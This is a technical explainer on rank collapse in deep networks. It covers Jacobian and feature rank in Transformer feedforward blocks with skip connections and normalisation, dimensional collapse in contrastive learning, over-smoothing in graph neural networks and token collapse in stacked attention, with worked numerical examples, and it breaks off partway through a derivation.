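An activation function can raise the rank of the features while lowering the rank of the Jacobian. The points (2, −2), (−2, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lie on a line through the origin, so their feature matrix has rank one. ReLU turns them into (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have rank two. But each original point has one negative coordinate, and small changes to that coordinate don't affect the output, so the Jacobian of ReLU at each of these points has rank one instead of two.

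A plain network can avoid losing Jacobian rank only under dynamical isometry, meaning that all singular values of the Jacobian stay close to one. This requires orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect without stretching, and an activation whose derivative is close to 1 or −1 for most inputs. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) explains that this leaves two kinds of activation, both unattractive. Nearly linear activations add little to what the network can compute. The absolute value preserves every singular value but drives different inputs towards the same features. ReLU cannot achieve dynamical isometry.

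### Restoring rank with a skip connection

Everett's main subject is how the feedforward block of a Transformer copes with this loss. The blocks have the form

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\beta\,W_{\mathrm{down}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{up}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the branch. The running sum $h_\ell$ is the residual stream. The networks contain no attention layers, and most of the measurements are at initialisation, before any training. The standard test network has 48 blocks, a width of 256, ReLU activations and RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalisation that rescales each row without subtracting its mean.

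Without skip connections, the effective rank of the Jacobian collapsed over the 48 blocks. With a skip connection around every block, it declined smoothly and much more slowly. When Everett placed a skip connection around only every fourth block, the rank fell through the blocks and jumped back up at each skip connection.

The jump comes from adding the identity matrix $I$. If the branch has a Jacobian with singular values 1 and 0.01 along two fixed axes, its effective rank is 1.06. Adding the identity changes these values to 2 and 1.01 and raises the effective rank to 1.89, because the signal can now bypass the branch, which is itself unchanged.

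A weaker branch makes the identity more dominant. When Everett reduced $\beta$ from 1 to $1/\sqrt{48}$, or about 0.14, the skip connections restored nearly all of the rank. The cost is easiest to see with two blocks, whose branches have Jacobians $J_1$ and $J_2$:

$$(I+\beta J_2)(I+\beta J_1)=I+\beta(J_1+J_2)+\beta^2J_2J_1.$$

Only the last term passes through both branches. At $\beta=0.1$ its weight is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for each branch alone. The blocks then hardly build on one another's results and act mostly like an ensemble of shallow networks whose outputs are added.

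Multiplying out 48 blocks gives $2^{48}$ paths, each of which takes either the branch or the skip at every block. Everett grouped the paths by the number of branches they pass through and measured each group's total contribution. At $\beta=1$, the largest contribution came from paths that pass through three branches. At $\beta=1/\sqrt{48}$, it came from the path that skips every branch.

Everett therefore sees a trade-off between losing rank and behaving like an ensemble. Many leading language models keep $\beta=1$, which suggests that weakening the branch has some practical drawback. But the size of a gradient path is only indirect evidence about composition. Everett points out that a small gradient can still have a large effect on what a network learns, and that neighbouring layers might gradually learn to work together through short paths alone.

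### Where the normalisation goes

The same trade-off explains why the placement of normalisation affects rank. Everett defines the branch-to-skip ratio as the size of the branch's Jacobian relative to the identity,

$$r_\ell=\frac{\|\beta J_\ell\|_F}{\|I\|_F}.$$

Let $\alpha$ multiply all the initial weights. A branch with two matrices then has strength $\beta\alpha^2$. Under Pre-Norm, the ratio is this strength divided by the size of the residual stream, up to a constant that depends on the activation.

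Pre-Norm does not rescale the stream. Each block adds an output of roughly fixed size in a nearly unrelated direction, so the stream grows like $\sqrt{\ell}$ and the ratio shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Under Everett's formula with $\alpha=\beta=1$, the ratio falls from 1 at the first block to about 0.2 at the 48th. Each later block therefore loses less rank, and the total loss levels off. Post-Norm rescales the stream after every block, which keeps the ratio constant, so every block keeps losing rank.

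A rival explanation is that each normalisation layer deletes one direction from the Jacobian, because rescaling a vector to a fixed length makes the output insensitive to changes in that length. Under Post-Norm every path passes through the normalisation layers, while under Pre-Norm the skip connection bypasses them. Everett tested this explanation by treating the scale as a constant when computing the Jacobian, which leaves the features unchanged but deletes no direction. The effective rank changed by at most 0.4% of the width. A network without normalisation also lost rank as fast as Post-Norm. Both results are strong evidence against this explanation, at least at initialisation.

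For each placement of normalization, Everett found that the effective rank depends on branch strength and depth almost entirely through the product $\beta\alpha^2\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of blocks, so a network four times as deep needs a branch half as strong to keep the same rank. At 384 blocks, the combined contribution of paths through a single branch was 14 times as large as the skip connection's under Post-Norm and 2.4 times as large under Pre-Norm.

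### The trainability test

To test whether the starting rank matters, Everett trained networks of 12 to 384 blocks on CIFAR-10, with $\beta=1$ and both branch matrices of size 256 × 256. Everett tried learning rates (training step sizes) from 0.00003 to 0.01. The table gives the largest rate, rounded to one significant digit, at which a network still reached 40% accuracy. Random guessing gives 10%.

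| Placement and $\alpha$ | 12 blocks | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm, all values | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Post-Norm, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Post-Norm, 1 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | none | none |
| Post-Norm, 2 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | none | none | none |
| Post-Norm, 4 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | none | none | none |

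The Pre-Norm networks kept an effective rank above 20% of the width, and all of them trained. Accuracy fell towards chance in Post-Norm networks whose starting rank was 1–2% of the width. At $\alpha=1$, the best accuracy was 18% with 192 blocks and at chance with 384. The range of workable learning rates had already narrowed at 24 and 48 blocks, where the best accuracy had not yet fallen.

Starting rank is therefore a useful warning sign, but the test does not show that low rank caused the failures, because changing the depth, the starting weights or the placement of normalisation also changes the sizes of gradients and updates. CIFAR-10 is so easy that a shallow network does about as well as a deep one, so the test shows whether a network trains at all but gives little evidence of whether it makes good use of its depth.

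### Why the block has two matrices

Although skip connections can restore rank, Everett shows that putting one around every matrix causes a different collapse, in the features. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its average output is positive in every coordinate. When ReLU's output goes straight into the residual stream, every block adds a component along the same direction, (1, 1, …, 1).

For a standard Gaussian input $z$, the share of the squared size that lies in this common component is

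$$c=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}=\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2}=\frac1\pi\approx0.318.$$

Everett derives the same cosine similarity between the average outputs of any two blocks, and measured 0.320. Because these outputs partly align, their sum grows in proportion to depth. In a network of width 256, the effective rank of the features dropped to 4% of the width after 128 blocks and 1% after 512.

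A second matrix after the activation turns each block's common component in a different random direction. The measured similarity fell to 0.002, the sum grew only about as fast as $\sqrt{\ell}$, and the effective rank stayed near half the width. Normalisation can also prevent the collapse if it subtracts the mean after the activation. In that position, mean subtraction kept the rank of the single-matrix network at 74.5% of the width, while RMSNorm left it at 0.8%. Centring the branch's input only delayed the collapse, because the activation creates a new mean each time.

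This collapse did surprisingly little harm, at least on an easy task. With Pre-Norm, single-matrix and two-matrix networks reached accuracies within a percentage point of each other on CIFAR-10 at every depth up to 1,000, even though the single-matrix network's features started with an effective rank of about two. This may be because training can easily remove a shared offset.

In most Transformers, $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ expands the width about fourfold and $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ contracts it again. The Jacobian of the branch is $W_{\mathrm{down}}DW_{\mathrm{up}}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of activation derivatives. ReLU sets about half of these derivatives to zero, which removes the corresponding rows of $W_{\mathrm{up}}$. With 256 inputs and 256 hidden units, about 128 rows remain, too few to span the input space. With 512 hidden units, there are just enough, so ReLU needs a twofold expansion.

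At exactly twofold expansion, the smallest singular value of $DW_{\mathrm{up}}$ is close to zero. The largest singular value is 5.8 times the smallest at fourfold expansion and 3 times at eightfold. The full branch still has some very weak directions because of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, but its effective rank rises with the expansion. Increasing the expansion adds parameters but, unlike weakening the branch, doesn't push the network towards an ensemble.

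### From random weights to trained ones

Everett's account assumes that the branches of different blocks are unrelated, which holds for random weights. In trained GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, Everett found average similarities of 0.18 and 0.15 between the Jacobians of different feedforward branches. The residual stream also grew faster than at initialisation, which should make the skip connection more dominant in the deep layers and protect their rank.

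But *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) found that the overall Jacobian of a trained language model, computed over whole Transformer blocks including attention, can have a very low effective rank. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank from the first layer to the last was 6.7 out of 4,096 directions. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 at the end. The drop was steepest in the early layers, where a few strongly amplified directions dominated the rest. The branch-to-skip ratio is therefore not enough to predict rank in a trained model.

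Fernando and Guitchounts compute effective rank from squared singular values, so their figures are not comparable with Everett's. In Llama, about seven directions dominate, but many others may still pass through weakly. The fall in OLMo's effective rank is more informative because both values are computed with the same formula.

Training can lower the rank of features too. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) tracks a stack of residual feedforward layers as it trains on synthetic sequences. At the start, the effective rank of the features was almost the same at the first and last layers, with a ratio of 1.05. After 10,000 steps, it decreased steadily from layer to layer. At the third layer, the rank stayed near 8 until step 8,000, then dropped abruptly to 3.4 between steps 9,000 and 10,000.

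*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that effective rank falls sharply during supervised training on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and more strongly in larger networks. Its version of effective rank can reach zero, unlike the entropy-based version, so only the trend is comparable.

One partial explanation from theory is that gradient descent tends to find low-rank weights when many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) traces the idea of this implicit bias to 2017 work on matrix factorisation, and credits a 2019 paper by Arora and colleagues with showing that depth strengthens the bias. However, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) notes that the theory of this bias in deep factorisations covers gradient descent and its continuous-time version, not the optimisers people use in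 practice.

### Two causes in contrastive learning

Jing and colleagues applied this theory to contrastive learning, where training pulls together the features of two distorted copies of a picture and pushes apart the features of different pictures. They found two causes of dimensional collapse.

One is strong augmentation, meaning distortions that are large compared with the differences between pictures. For a single linear layer $W$, they derived

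$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WS,\qquad S=\Sigma_{\text{pictures}}-\Sigma_{\text{copies}}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{pictures}}$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between pictures, and $\Sigma_{\text{copies}}$ is the same quantity for copies of one picture. If $S$ stays fixed, the solution is $W(t)=W(0)e^{St}$. A direction in which the copies differ more than the pictures do has a negative eigenvalue and decays exponentially. If the eigenvalue is −0.5, less than 1% of it is left at time 10. Shrinking such a direction helps the objective because the direction mostly makes matching copies look different. In a simulation with a 16 × 16 weight matrix, Jing and colleagues added noise to eight of the input directions, and strong enough noise drove singular values of the weights towards zero.

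The other cause is the implicit bias, which needs at least two layers but no strong augmentation. In a two-layer linear network, the directions of the two weight matrices gradually align. After that, each matched pair of singular values obeys

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=\sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,s,\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=\sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,s,$$

where $s$ is the positive strength of $S$ in that direction. Each layer's growth depends on the size of the other, so strong directions pull ahead. Suppose $s=1$ throughout, and both layers start with a singular value of 1 in one direction and 0.5 in another. By time 0.4 these have grown to 2.24 and 0.56. In the product of the two layers, the ratio between the directions has gone from 4 to 16. The weak direction has not shrunk but has fallen far behind. In a single layer, both directions would have grown by the same factor.

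Their simulations were consistent with this. With one layer, no dimensions collapsed, and each added layer collapsed more dimensions, with or without ReLU. They also trained a large image network on ImageNet with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, and tested its features with a linear classifier. SimCLR normally puts a small network called a projector between the features and the loss, and discards it after training. Without the projector, the features collapsed and accuracy was 51.5%. A linear projector raised accuracy to 61.1% and a nonlinear one to 66.5%.

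A fixed low-rank projector reached 62.3%, slightly better than the trainable linear one, while an orthogonal projector, which has full rank, reached only 52.2%. The projector therefore seems to help by being low-rank itself, which keeps the features before it from losing rank. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their linear theory cannot fully explain why the nonlinear projector works.

### What later work adds

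Papers published since that 2021 analysis have narrowed down where the loss occurs and added another cause. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, object that the earlier search for causes relied on toy examples. They compared layers of image networks trained with and without a projector on three datasets. Removing the projector sharply reduced the smaller singular values of the final layer's features but hardly changed those of the layer before. Some of the final layer's weights had also shrunk almost to zero.

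The damage was concentrated in the layer whose output enters the loss, which suggests that the layers do not all lose rank together. Regularising the weights of that last layer alone improved SimCLR's accuracy by more than one percentage point on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The proofs of Manna and colleagues treat the final layers as linear, so the evidence from full networks is mainly empirical.

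The learning rate can also cause collapse. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, prove that the usual contrastive loss has zero gradient when all features lie on one line through the origin, so the loss cannot move a network out of exactly that state. They then simulated 50 random points in 50 dimensions that only repel one another. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 the points spread out, but at 1 they overshot, drifted in a common direction and collapsed onto a line.

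Repulsion should prevent collapse, but in this simulation it caused collapse without any weight matrices or augmentation. However, the simulation moves the points directly, so its learning rates do not apply to a network's weights.

Repulsion may not be enough at moderate learning rates either. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), contrastive training started with a higher effective rank than training that only matched copies, but the rank did not stabilize on its own over five random seeds. Adding an explicit term to spread the features kept the rank stable in most settings, but in one it stayed low because the matching term's gradient overpowered the spreading term's.

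## Why repeated averaging on a graph drives features into a shared subspace

A graph convolution can lose directions even if its weight matrices preserve all of them, because averaging over neighbours shrinks some differences between nodes faster than others. Repeated averaging is a form of power iteration, in which repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix turns it towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Roth uses this connection to simplify earlier proofs of over-smoothing.

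### A separate rate for each pattern

An eigenvector $v_i$ of the aggregation matrix $\hat A$ is a pattern of values over the nodes. Averaging multiplies the whole pattern by a number, its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, without changing its shape. For the usual graph matrices, any feature matrix is a sum of such patterns:

$$X^{(0)}=\sum_i v_i\,c_i^\top,\qquad \hat A^kX^{(0)}=\sum_i\lambda_i^k\,v_i\,c_i^\top.$$

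The vector $c_i$ holds the amount of pattern $i$ in each feature column. On a connected graph with self-connections, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and all the others are smaller in absolute value, so repeated averaging shrinks every pattern toward zero except the one with eigenvalue 1.

A path of three nodes is enough to show this. Each node takes the plain average of itself and its neighbours:

$$\hat A=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&1/2&1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

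| Pattern over the three nodes | Eigenvalue | Size after 10 layers, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1/2 | about 1/1,000 |
| (3, −4, 3) | −1/6 | about 1/60,000,000 |

The surviving pattern is the component that all nodes share. The spectral gap here is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and a larger gap would mean faster smoothing. Guan and Shi find a similar link between the decay rate and the graph's spectrum when they treat depth as continuous diffusion.

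Suppose the three nodes start with the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The first column is then

$$(1,0,0)=\tfrac27(1,1,1)+\tfrac12(1,0,-1)+\tfrac1{14}(3,-4,3),$$

and the second column is the same except for a minus sign before the 1/2. After ten layers, every entry is within 0.0005 of 2/7, so the nodes have almost merged into one point.

### What centring and rescaling leave behind

Subtracting the average row removes the component all nodes share and leaves the small differences between them. The shape of these differences changes with depth because the third pattern shrinks three times as fast per layer as the second.

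| Layers | Larger singular value after centring | Smaller singular value | Effective rank | Correlation between the two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.93 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.096 | 1.56 | −0.93 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 1.26 | −0.99 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.00007 | 1.02 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Dividing each column by its standard deviation moves the nodes apart again. After ten layers, it puts them at about (1.22, −1.22), (0, 0) and (−1.22, 1.22). Both columns have their full variance back, but the second is the negative of the first, so the nodes lie on a line. Removing the mean and restoring the variance therefore turns complete collapse into dimensional collapse.

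Normalising after every layer would give the same result here. Averaging leaves a constant column constant, so the mean can be subtracted after each layer or only at the end, and rescaling a column multiplies all its patterns by the same factor. A column with none of the second pattern, such as (0, 1, 0), would keep the third pattern instead, but almost any small change to the column would remove this exception.

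Activation functions can change the outcome by creating new patterns between rounds of averaging. In Roth's untrained ReLU networks, the features did not converge to rank one when batch normalisation or pair normalisation (which keeps the overall distance between nodes constant) followed the graph convolutions.

### Theorems that need small weights

Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, extended the analysis to networks with weights and ReLU. They use the symmetric normalisation and measure the distance $d(X)$ from the features to the subspace in which only the dominant pattern is left. Let $\lambda$ be the size of the largest remaining eigenvalue and $s$ the largest singular value of any weight matrix. Averaging multiplies the distance by at most $\lambda$, and a weight matrix multiplies it by at most $s$. ReLU cannot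 increase it, because the dominant pattern has no negative entries. Together, these bounds give

$$d(X^{(k)})\le(s\lambda)^k\,d(X^{(0)}).$$

If $s\lambda<1$, the distance falls to zero exponentially. If $s<1$, the features themselves shrink to zero, so the theorem is informative only when $1\le s<1/\lambda$.

On the citation network Cora, $1/\lambda$ is about 1.0036, only slightly above 1, so Oono and Suzuki added random edges to Cora until this threshold rose to 1.11. Networks with $s$ above the threshold were more accurate than those below it in almost every configuration. Accuracy also correlated (0.545) with the size of the features' component outside the subspace relative to the component inside. Oono and Suzuki point out that $s$ itself correlated with accuracy, so the experiment cannot show that the outside component caused the improvement.

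They also prove that the threshold grows without limit on large random graphs that are dense enough. But for a graph with 20,000 nodes, at 95% confidence, their formula gives a threshold above 1 only if the average node has roughly 700 neighbours.

Cai and Wang (2020), in *A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks*, gave a simpler proof using Dirichlet energy. Each layer with one weight matrix satisfies

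$$E(X^{(k+1)})\le s^2\lambda^2\,E(X^{(k)}).$$

The proof also covers LeakyReLU. With ReLU or LeakyReLU, multiplying by a positive number before the activation has the same effect as multiplying after it, so the activation preserves the correction for node degree. Tanh and the sigmoid function lack this property, and the proof covers them only if all nodes have the same degree.

Cai and Wang compute $\lambda$ as one minus the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $I-\hat A$, which overlooks large negative eigenvalues of $\hat A$. For example, in a graph with two groups of three nodes, where each node is connected to itself and to all three nodes in the other group, the eigenvalues of $\hat A$ other than 1 are 1/4 and −1/2. Cai and Wang's formula gives $\lambda=1/4$, so each averaging step should reduce the energy at least 16-fold. But if the features are +1 on one group and −1 on the other, the energy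 falls only 4-fold. The bound holds if $\lambda$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than 1, which is 1/2 here.

Both theorems concern absolute differences, which also vanish when small weights shrink all the features. Cai and Wang acknowledge this in a footnote that calls over-smoothing "a misnomer" for what they prove, and they leave the energy relative to feature size as an open problem. The theorems also give only upper bounds, so they don't determine what happens when $s\lambda>1$. Several authors inferred that large weights might instead move nodes too far apart.

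### Relative collapse at any weight size

Roth and Liebig showed that larger weights do not solve the problem. Without activations, the features after $k$ layers are

$$X^{(k)}=\sum_i\lambda_i^k\,v_i\,\big(c_i^\top W_1W_2\cdots W_k\big).$$

Every pattern passes through the same product of weight matrices. Doubling all the weights doubles both the differences between nodes and the shared component at each layer. Measured over all feature directions together, the size of pattern $i$ relative to pattern $j$ changes by a factor of exactly $|\lambda_i|/|\lambda_j|$ per layer, whatever the weights.

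Weights can still favour some feature directions over others, which can delay the collapse for a particular input. Suppose the differences between nodes lie in column 2. The shared component starts out equally large but lies almost entirely in column 1, with only a thousandth as much in column 2. If averaging halves the differences and every weight matrix triples column 2, the differences grow 1.5-fold per layer and stay larger than the shared component through layer 9. But averaging does not shrink the shared component, so its small part in column 2 triples at every layer. By layer 20, the differences are only about a thousandth as large as the shared component.

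Features can permanently escape the shared subspace only if the weights cancel the shared component exactly. Roth and Liebig prove that the features of a linear network converge in probability to the dominant pattern, and argue that gradient descent is unlikely to find the exceptions. Even if it did, a slight change in the input would bring the shared component back.

Zhang and colleagues derive a rate of collapse for the linear networks with random weights described earlier. If the weight matrices are drawn independently from one distribution that meets a mild condition ruling out extreme values, the differences almost surely shrink relative to the shared component at the rate $|\lambda_2/\lambda_1|$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the largest and second-largest eigenvalues in magnitude. Trained weights are neither random nor independent of the features, so at ordinary depths a trained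 network could behave more like the example with the tripled column.

They also cover some networks with activations, provided that all features stay positive. Their proof measures how far a positive column $x$ is from being a multiple of a positive vector $y$:

$$d_H(x,y)=\log\frac{\text{largest ratio } x_i/y_i}{\text{smallest ratio } x_i/y_i}.$$

This quantity, the Hilbert distance, ignores the scale of both vectors. On the three-node path, one round of averaging turns (1, 2, 4) into (1.5, 2.33, 3). The ratio of the largest entry to the smallest drops from 4 to 2, so the distance to a constant column falls from $\log 4$ to $\log 2$. Non-negative weights cannot undo this reduction because they only add columns together, whereas negative weights can subtract one column from another and cancel much of what the two have in common.

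If every column approaches the same positive vector in this distance, the stable rank tends to one. ReLU and LeakyReLU leave positive numbers unchanged, so for these functions the result adds less to the linear theory than it might seem to. The proofs do not cover networks with weights of both signs and active non-linearities, and Zhang and colleagues note that the stable rank of such networks may not converge to one.

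### Degree-weighted collapse and copied columns

The symmetric normalisation has the same eigenvalues as plain averaging, but its dominant pattern is the square root of each node's degree. On the three-node path, counting self-connections, this pattern is $(\sqrt2,\sqrt3,\sqrt2)$, or about (1.41, 1.73, 1.41). The features approach

$$X\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.41\\1.73\\1.41\end{pmatrix}r^\top,$$

where $r$ is a single row vector. The middle node's features are 1.22 times as long as those of the end nodes, so the nodes are not identical. But every row is a multiple of $r$, and the matrix has rank one. On a connected graph, the features then distinguish nodes only by their degree.

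Every column is also a multiple of the same pattern, so any two nonzero columns have a correlation of 1 or −1. Roth and Liebig use this to explain over-correlation. Jin and colleagues had observed it in 2022, when they found that feature columns in deep graph networks grew more correlated with depth, even in networks that avoided over-smoothing. Under plain averaging, the columns become constant in the limit, so their correlation is undefined. Before then, their remaining variation follows the second pattern, which is why the columns in the three-node example became copies.

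Features can over-correlate without over-smoothing because the dominant pattern doesn't have to be smooth. For example, a network with negative edge weights can have a dominant pattern that gives neighbours opposite signs. Neighbouring nodes then stay different while the columns become copies of each other. In his thesis, Roth separates two causes: each layer amplifies the same patterns in every column, and repeating the layers lets one pattern dominate.

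If several eigenvalues share the largest size, the limiting rank can be higher than one. A graph with three unconnected parts has three independent patterns with eigenvalue 1, one for each part, so its features can keep a rank of three. The exact rank can also stay high when only one eigenvalue has the largest size. Oono and Suzuki construct a connected graph of four nodes whose features can have exact rank three at every depth. The eigenvalues of its averaging matrix are 1, about 0.56, about −0.15 and 0. After 20 layers, the pattern with eigenvalue 0.56 has shrunk to about a hundred-thousandth of its original size, so the features have rank one for most practical purposes.

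A skip connection slows the collapse in the three-node example but does not stop it. Adding the input to the average changes the eigenvalues to 2, 3/2 and 5/6, so the second pattern loses a quarter of its relative size per layer. After ten layers, about 5.6% of that relative size is left, compared with 0.1% without the skip connection. Roth's untrained graph convolutional networks also converged to rank one with skip connections. Feeding the initial features back in at every layer prevented the collapse at the usual weight scale, but not when Roth doubled all the weights, probably because the growing features became much larger than the fixed contribution from the input.

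Another approach is to use several aggregation matrices with different dominant patterns:

$$X'=\hat A_1XW_1+\hat A_2XW_2.$$

Different columns can then amplify different patterns. The two terms must use different graph matrices, since $\hat AXW_1+\hat AXW_2$ equals the single term $\hat AX(W_1+W_2)$. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that the smallest number of such terms needed to express a linear layer is a fixed property of that layer, although the same layer can be written with more terms.

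Roth and Liebig tested this idea on nine datasets with eight-layer ReLU networks that learned their own edge weights. Networks with two unrestricted aggregation matrices fitted the labels almost perfectly within 250 training steps. Networks with one matrix took much longer and were unstable on most datasets. Networks with two softmax-normalised matrices, which both preserve constant columns and therefore share a dominant pattern, were also unstable on most datasets. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, widening the features to as many as 128 dimensions did not help. These results are good evidence that the restriction matters in networks with activations, but the experiments measured only fit to the training labels, not accuracy on new nodes.

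Averaging can also contribute to collapse across a dataset of graphs. *On Understanding and Mitigating the Dimensional Collapse of Graph Contrastive Learning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that average all the nodes of a graph into one vector. In its example, two distorted copies of a five-node ring each lose a different node, so the two averages share three of their four node features. The copies therefore look alike before any training, and the same few dimensions are large in both. Sun and colleagues argue, more intuitively than rigorously, that contrastive training then mostly enlarges those dimensions to the detriment of the rest.

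### Attention matrices that change at every layer

Like Transformers, graph attention networks recompute their aggregation matrix at every layer, so the eigenvectors also change and simple power iteration no longer applies. Knowing that each matrix has small eigenvalues is not enough either. The matrices

$$B_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

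have only zero eigenvalues, but alternating them multiplies some vectors by 4 every two steps.

In *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023) show that differences between nodes shrink exponentially, whatever sequence of attention matrices the network computes. They use the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest long-run growth rate per step of any product of matrices from a given set. The rows of an attention matrix sum to one, so every such matrix preserves a feature that has the same value at every node. Once they remove this common component, the joint spectral radius of the remaining matrices is below 1. The argument assumes that attention never gives an edge less than some fixed minimum weight, and that the product of the feature weights stays bounded. Roth and Liebig extend the result to relative differences and weights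 of any size, but only for linear networks with a single attention head.

Collapse can be very slow when the minimum edge weight is tiny. Suppose every node on the three-node path gives itself a weight of 0.98 and divides the rest among its neighbours. The difference between the two ends shrinks by 2% per layer, so 82% of it is left after ten layers, and it takes about 340 layers to fall to a thousandth of its original size. Learned attention can delay over-smoothing beyond any practical depth, but in this example it does so by hardly mixing information between nodes.

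### Smoothing that removes noise

Some averaging is useful because it can remove noise faster than it removes the differences between classes. Oono and Suzuki describe a 2019 analysis by NT and Maehara, who treat a graph convolution as a low-pass filter, which keeps patterns that vary slowly over the graph and weakens the rest. NT and Maehara assume that the true signal varies slowly and the noise varies quickly.

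The earlier graph, with two groups of 50 nodes joined by a single edge, fits this assumption well. Let the true feature be +1 in one group and −1 in the other, and add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every node. Classifying nodes by sign then gets about 16% of them wrong. One round of averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.14 and leaves almost no errors. The pattern that separates the groups has an eigenvalue of about 0.9992, so halving it would take more than 800 layers. This graph therefore has a wide range of depths at which averaging has removed most of the noise but little of the signal.

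The range is much narrower on real graphs, and it can vanish if connected nodes usually belong to different classes. An example is the graph with two groups of three, where each node connects to itself and to the whole other group. If the groups are the classes and the noise is the same, the separating pattern has an eigenvalue of −1/2. One round of averaging halves both the signal and the noise, so a classifier that allows for the change of sign still gets 16% of the nodes wrong. A second round halves the signal again but reduces the noise only from 0.5 to 0.42, which raises the error rate to 28%. The noise falls less this time because much of what remains is in the shared component, which averaging preserves.

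## Why stacked attention layers make tokens alike

Attention can make tokens alike much faster than a graph convolution makes nodes alike, because attention computes its averaging weights from the features, while a graph convolution uses a fixed aggregation matrix. As tokens become more similar, their rows of the attention matrix do too, so the next layer gives them all nearly the same average.

### Averaging weights that follow the features

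Two tokens with one feature each are enough to show the effect. Let the features be $+a$ and $-a$, let the score of a pair be the product of its two features, and set every learned weight to 1. Each token's score with itself is then $a^2$, and its score with the other token is $-a^2$. After softmax and averaging, the features are $+a'$ and $-a'$, where

$$a'=a\tanh(a^2).$$

When $a$ is small, $\tanh(a^2)$ is close to $a^2$, so the layer roughly cubes $a$. The table starts from $a=1$ and compares this network with one that reuses its first layer's attention weights in every later layer.

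| Layer | Recomputed weight on the token itself | $a$ with recomputed weights | $a$ with the first layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.063 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.502 | 0.00024 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.000000000015 | 0.26 |

Dong and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their measure of collapse is the residual $\mathrm{res}(X)$, which is what remains of the feature matrix after subtracting from every token the one vector that fits them all best. It is zero when all tokens are identical. They measure its size by the geometric mean of its largest column sum and its largest row sum, using absolute values. For $L$ attention layers with one head each, no skip connections and no feedforward blocks, they show that

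$$\|\mathrm{res}(X^{(L)})\|\le\left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}}\|\mathrm{res}(X^{(0)})\|^{3^L}.$$

In every layer, the size of the query-key weights $W_QW_K^\top$ times the size of the value weights $W_V$ is at most $\beta$. With $H$ heads per layer, $\beta H$ replaces $\beta$.

The third power comes from the scores. Each token can be written as a shared vector plus a deviation. Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change its softmax, so the rows of the attention matrix can differ only through the term that multiplies one token's deviation by another's, which is quadratic in the deviations. The layer then multiplies the differences between rows by the deviations, which raises the power to three.

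Suppose $4\beta/\sqrt{d_k}=0.5$ and the residual starts at 1. The bound is then 0.5 after one layer, 0.06 after two and 0.0001 after three. Halving at each layer would give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

The bound shrinks only if the weights and the initial residual are small enough. With the same constant of 0.5 but an initial residual of 2, the bound grows to 4 after one layer, so it doesn't guarantee that the residual shrinks. Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic because they saw collapse even when the condition was far from met. In the two-token example, the constant is 4 and the initial residual is 1.41, so the bound after one layer is about 11, but the actual residual falls to 1.08.

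Collapse is guaranteed only if the weights are limited, though, because large weights can prevent it even without skip connections. If the value weight in the example is 2 instead of 1, tokens that start at ±0.7 still collapse, but tokens that start at ±1 move further apart at every layer. Their attention scores also grow, so each token soon attends almost entirely to itself.

### Paths through the layers

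To handle several heads and skip connections, Dong and colleagues multiply out the whole network, much as Everett did with feedforward blocks. At each layer, a path passes through one of the heads or takes the skip connection. Leaving out biases, the output is the sum over all paths of

$$P_{h_L}\cdots P_{h_1}\,X\,W_{h_1}\cdots W_{h_L},$$

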